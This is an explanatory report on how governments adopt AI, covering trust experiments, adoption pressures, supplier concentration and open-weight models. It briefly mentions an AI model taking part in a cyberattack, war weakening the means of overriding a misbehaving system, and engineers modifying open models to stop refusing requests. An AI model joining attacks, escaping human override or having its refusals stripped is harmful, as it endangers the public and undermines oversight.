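*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) tested how descriptions of government AI affect people's attitudes. The researchers analysed answers from 1,198 British adults recruited through Prolific. Each person read short scenarios about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions, with one of five versions chosen at random for each topic. In the first version, officials did the work. In the second, AI handled routine tasks and brought benefits such as efficiency. The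 other three described the same benefits but added a warning. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which made it harder to report only the results they liked.

| Version | Average trust in government | Average feeling of lost control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | about 4.50 |
| AI, with a warning that the state will come to depend on it | Lower than with officials | 5.43 |
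| AI, with a warning that its decisions are hard to challenge | Lower than with officials | 5.36 |
| AI, with a warning that its workings are hard to understand | Lower than with officials | 5.43 |

People trusted the government more when they read only about the benefits of AI, but they felt less in control. The warning about dependence raised the share of people who felt a loss of control from 45.4% to 81.6%. After reading any of the three warnings, about two thirds or more wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success", meaning that early benefits encourage governments to use more AI until people notice the drawbacks and turn against it.

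The effects are large, but the comparison is a little unfair to AI. People who read the warnings learned about serious drawbacks of AI, while those who read about officials didn't learn that officials can also be slow, biased or hard to challenge. The experiment shows that people respond strongly to warnings about AI, but it doesn't show that using AI in government will have the same effect. It also covers one country and measures attitudes minutes after people read the text. In a Belgian experiment described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), general information about ethical AI had little effect on trust, and people's existing attitudes mattered more.

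Distrust has slowed governments' adoption of AI less than one might expect from these numbers. Most people never see the chatbot that an official uses to draft a letter, so they have little reason to object to it. Distrust is more likely to slow adoption when people have to deal with an AI system themselves, or when a scandal gives a court or legislature reason to step in.

### Rivalry, staff cuts, cheaper models and crises

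Armed forces feel the pressure of rivalry most, since a commander can't easily tell how far an enemy has got. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that wars that aren't between great powers could also push governments to deploy AI. War could weaken the institutions meant to detect and override a misbehaving system at the same time as armies came to rely more on AI. But the paper leaves open whether leaders at war would choose a powerful weapon they might not be able to control over a more predictable one.

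Staff cuts seem likely to speed up the purchase of AI more than its careful use. An agency that loses a fifth of its caseworkers has a strong reason to automate, and fewer people are left to object. But it may also lose the technologists who would install the system and the caseworkers who would check it. Brookings suggests that tying AI to job cuts, as DOGE did, may also make the remaining staff more reluctant to use it.

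Models are also getting cheaper to run, but an agency's bill can still rise because introductory prices are ending and agents use far more computing power than chatbots. If an agent task uses 50 times as many tokens as a chat request, and the price of a token halves every year, it will take between five and six years for the task to cost what the chat request costs now. An agency that switches to the newest model each year may wait longer, because new models often cost more than the ones they replace. Officials at all five agencies that GAO recently examined said AI costs were hard to understand, according to a FedScoop article by McKinsey partners.

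A crisis can override several obstacles at once, because leaders find emergency money and skip the usual approvals. When American states faced a wave of fraudulent unemployment claims during the Covid pandemic, more than twenty adopted ID.me, a private service that compares a selfie with an identity document. The federal tax authority planned to require the same face check for online accounts, but dropped the requirement in February 2022 after politicians and privacy groups objected. Although ID.me used older AI, these cases show that a crisis can speed up adoption and that opposition can reverse it when the emergency is less severe.

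### Does waiting make a rush more likely?

Vaintrob gives three reasons for the US government to adopt AI early. It could respond better to severe dangers from AI, democratic institutions would be less likely to lose influence to companies and other groups that use AI well, and a rushed adoption later would become less likely. Her argument about the rush runs roughly as follows:

1. Agencies fall behind because the old obstacles persist, while companies gain experience and profits that help them use the next generation of AI.
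2. The pressure on agencies to automate grows as the gap widens.
3. A crisis or a change in political priorities suddenly makes adoption urgent.
4. By then the systems are more capable and more agentic, so they need more testing, but agencies have less time to test them. There may also be fewer suppliers, which would weaken the government's bargaining position.

She doesn't want governments to adopt everything as fast as possible. She accepts that even steady adoption could make officials too comfortable with AI and lead them to automate more than they can safely handle. Since agencies tend to drop burdensome safeguards in an emergency, she prefers a few strong ones that are easy to follow. She also wants outside experts to prepare teams that could join the government at short notice. These teams would need security clearances, access to systems and officials willing to listen, so agencies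 would have to arrange much of this before an emergency.

Critics object that Vaintrob gives no real evidence that gradual adoption is safer than a quick expansion. Whether it is safer depends partly on how people discover mistakes. Suppose an agency decides a million cases a year and its new system wrongly refuses 2% of them. If appeals take six months to expose the flaw, an agency that started with a tenth of its cases will have wronged 1,000 people, while one that switched all its cases at once will have wronged 10,000. But if it takes 1,000 wrong refusals to expose the flaw, both agencies harm the same number of people, and the one that switched all at once discovers the flaw in under three weeks. Gradual adoption therefore protects people mainly from flaws that take time to notice, as many serious ones do, such as the loss of skills or a model that misbehaves only rarely.

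A conspicuous failure could slow or speed up a government's adoption of AI, depending on what failed. If an AI system wrongly cuts off thousands of pensions, ministers may well suspend it. If hackers get through defences that staff ran by hand, or an attack succeeds after analysts missed a warning in a pile of unread reports, ministers may decide they had too little AI. Even a failure of AI doesn't always deter buyers. In August 2026, US agencies gained access to OpenAI's newer models only weeks after one of those models had taken part in a cyberattack.

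Early adoption could also make AI harder to regulate. Officials who depend on a product may not want to restrict the company that makes it, and government spending gives developers more money to build stronger models. The effect on revenue is probably small, since businesses and consumers buy much more AI than governments do. Dependence is a bigger worry, and Vaintrob's best answer to it is that a government without its own expertise would depend even more on what companies tell it. But expertise doesn't help much if politicians don't want to regulate, and critics think this lack of will is the larger problem.

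Vaintrob published her argument in April 2025, before US agencies bought chatbots for millions of staff. Adoption has since been fast for drafting help and slow for agents with real authority. Whether the early purchases reduce the risk of a later rush depends on what agencies learn from them. An office that has tested models on its own cases, cleaned up its records and kept notes on errors is better prepared for agents than one whose staff have mainly learned to write emails faster. GAO found that the agencies it examined weren't systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. Vaintrob's argument is a good reason to build expertise early, but a much weaker reason to buy more licences.

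### How countries compare

International measures of government AI use give very different impressions because they count different things. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 35 of 36 member countries use AI in at least one area of government. A country with one tool counts the same as a country with a thousand, and older kinds of AI are included. The United States and Germany didn't take part. The data come from 2023 and 2024, so they miss most of the expansion since then.

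In the OECD's data, 86% of countries used AI in internal processes and 75% in public services, but only 36% used it in policymaking and 33% in oversight. The most common use of generative AI, found in 56% of countries, was to support public servants with tasks such as drafting and searching. Many countries had AI strategies, but only 39% required a risk assessment before deployment, 31% audited systems afterwards, and 28% reported measuring the impact of any use.

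Public First's index measures public servants' experience of AI in ten countries, using survey answers about enthusiasm, training, access to tools, clear permission and how well AI fits into daily work. Singapore, Saudi Arabia and India score highest, for different reasons. Singapore gives staff clear rules and shared tools, Saudi Arabia has pushed a national rollout from the top, and India scores well partly because its public servants are optimistic about AI. Germany, France and Japan are "cautious adopters".

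The two rankings have little in common. France, for example, had every item that the OECD scores for AI maturity, such as a strategy, oversight bodies and some use in each area. But it was near the bottom in Public First's survey, with AI mostly limited to specialist projects. Both findings could be right if the French central government has good institutions and a few advanced projects that ordinary officials never use.

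Public servants can also like AI tools and still feel that they have less say in their jobs. Euronews (2026) reports that 80% of the public servants in Public First's survey felt empowered by AI. Africanews' *AI spending rising, citizen satisfaction lagging, report says* (2026) reports that in a separate survey by the consultancy Accenture and the World Governments Summit, the share of public servants who feel empowered fell from 87% to 73% in three years.

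Neither the OECD's measure nor Public First's covers China or the United Arab Emirates, and neither records whether AI informs officials, recommends outcomes or acts alone. Both are useful for finding obstacles, but they are weak evidence of which governments have given AI the most authority.

### A few suppliers and a few large buyers

Reliable market shares for AI sold to governments are hard to find, but the available figures suggest that a few companies matter a great deal. Three developers supplied the general-purpose models on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil by autumn 2026. In the US inventory of civilian government AI uses, contractors, alone or with agency staff, worked on about 63% of the uses whose developer is known.

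Most of these models run on cloud computing, a market that is even better documented. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30% to 40% of British customers' spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched supplier each year. These figures cover all customers, not just government, but they suggest that a ministry that buys models from three developers may still depend on one cloud company to run them.

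Some companies also operate at several levels of the AI supply chain. Microsoft sells office software, cloud computing and access to OpenAI's models. Palantir connects other developers' models to military and immigration records. A developer with a better model may therefore need a rival's cloud or an integrator's permission to connect before an agency can use the model. Expert help could let governments bargain harder, but only 58% of the countries in the OECD's data give their agencies central support for buying AI.

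AI buying is also concentrated in a few agencies. According to Vaintrob, the Defense Department accounted for 70% to 90% of US federal AI contracts, although it has historically accounted for less than half of federal IT spending. Her figures predate the one-dollar deals, which gave civilian agencies millions of accounts but added almost nothing to the value of contracts. Among civilian agencies, five large ones have reported more than half of all AI uses in each of the past three years. In 2025 the average large agency listed 211 uses and the average small one listed five. Suppliers have good reason to design products for their biggest customers, which may leave small agencies with tools that don't fit their work well.

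### What open-weight models make possible

A government without a leading AI developer can download an open-weight model instead of asking a foreign company for access. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months. The average gap in scores was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

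Open models lag further behind on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, where the leading open model comes from the Chinese company Z.ai, and at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. The overall average may also understate the lag if developers train open models to do well on public tests. The extra months may matter a lot to an intelligence agency that wants to break into a well-defended network, but probably not to a ministry that wants to summarise letters.

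The four months an open model takes to match a closed one is shorter than many governments' own delays. Suppose one ministry waits nine months for permission to use a closed model, about as long as the Pentagon took to add ChatGPT. Another waits four months for an equally capable open model and installs it in one month. The second ministry gets the capability four months sooner, unless its security office takes as long to approve open models as closed ones.

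The ministry then needs computers that can run the model, which it can rent from a cloud company or buy. In the OECD's data, 72% of countries had cloud capacity to support AI, but only 36% of national governments reported using specialised chips such as graphics processors. Running the model inside a closed government network keeps sensitive records away from the developer, and engineers can train it further on local languages and procedures. Spain also pays for public models in Spanish, Catalan, Valencian, Basque and Galician, rather than only adapting models made by others.

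Open weights also shift power from suppliers to governments. The developer can't withdraw the model, raise its price or refuse a particular use, and engineers can often modify it to stop refusing requests. That helps a country that fears foreign pressure, or a police force that wants a use other suppliers forbid. But the country still needs chips and skilled staff, and it depends on developers continuing to publish good models. If the leading companies stopped publishing them, its model would fall further and further behind.

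### Who buys, who supplies and who decides

To put AI into use, an institution needs access to a good model, data the model can use, legal power to deploy it, and freedom from people who can block it. The organisation that pays for a system may not be the one that supplies it or makes the final decision on its use. For example, a benefits agency may buy an AI agent from a developer and an integrator, but a court may decide whether the agent can refuse claims.

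| Actor | Main role | Access to models | Data | Legal power to deploy | Freedom from vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defence and security agencies | Buy, and decide on most uses | High: large budgets and competing suppliers, but slow security testing | High: huge collections, though secrecy and separate commands divide them | High: broad mandates, with extra rules for weapons | Medium: secrecy limits outside objections, but judges, commanders and suppliers can refuse |
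| Civilian ministries in large democracies | Buy, while central offices, legislatures and courts share the decisions | Medium to high: chatbots are easy to buy, agents less so | Medium: rich records, often old or scattered | Medium: the law reserves some decisions for officials | Low: budget offices, security teams, unions and courts can all cause delays |
| China's central government | Decides for others | High: capable domestic developers, some months behind the best American ones | High: large state databases, though ministries and regions don't always share | High: can order ministries and provinces to act | High: few independent checks, but leaders worry about safety and wasted money |
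| China's local governments | Buy or install, within Beijing's rules | High: domestic open-weight models | Medium: direct control of local records only | Medium: Beijing sets the limits | Medium: little local opposition, but Beijing can intervene |
| Small centralised states such as the UAE | Leaders decide and ministries buy | Medium: foreign partners or open models | Medium to high: few ministries and a shared digital identity | High: leaders can change rules quickly | High at home, but foreign governments can restrict chips and suppliers can refuse |
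| Frontier developers | Supply others, and decide on their own internal use | Highest: can use models before release | High for their own code and research, low for government records | High inside the company, none over the public | High inside the company, though governments can impose limits |
| Cloud suppliers and integrators | Supply and connect | High: can offer several developers' models | Medium: can often reach customers' data, but only under contract | Low: act on a customer's authority | Medium: customers can refuse them, but find it costly to leave |

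The ratings are judgements, and adding them up would be misleading because one missing resource can hold up everything else. A ministry with excellent models and full legal power still can't automate permits if nobody has connected the databases. The ratings also depend on how much authority the AI gets. A civilian ministry can adopt a drafting assistant almost as easily as an army can, but it faces many more objections if it wants an AI agent to stop someone's payments.

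Access to models is becoming less of an advantage, at least among institutions that can afford to run them, because open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months. Developers that keep their strongest models private are the main exception. Data, law and vetoes change more slowly than access does. A government can download a model in an afternoon but may need years to link its records or rewrite the rules on who may decide a claim.

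Many of the faster projects so far have paired organisations that each had something the other lacked. US immigration officers had legal power and government records, and Palantir had software to link those records. Districts in Shenzhen had documents to process, and DeepSeek had published a model they could use. The UAE's leaders can overrule ministries, and the country relies partly on foreign companies for technology. A partner that is easy to replace has little say over how the others use its product, as Anthropic found when the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. A partner whose product connects the parts of a project is much harder to replace, even if another organisation makes the model and a third signs the decisions.
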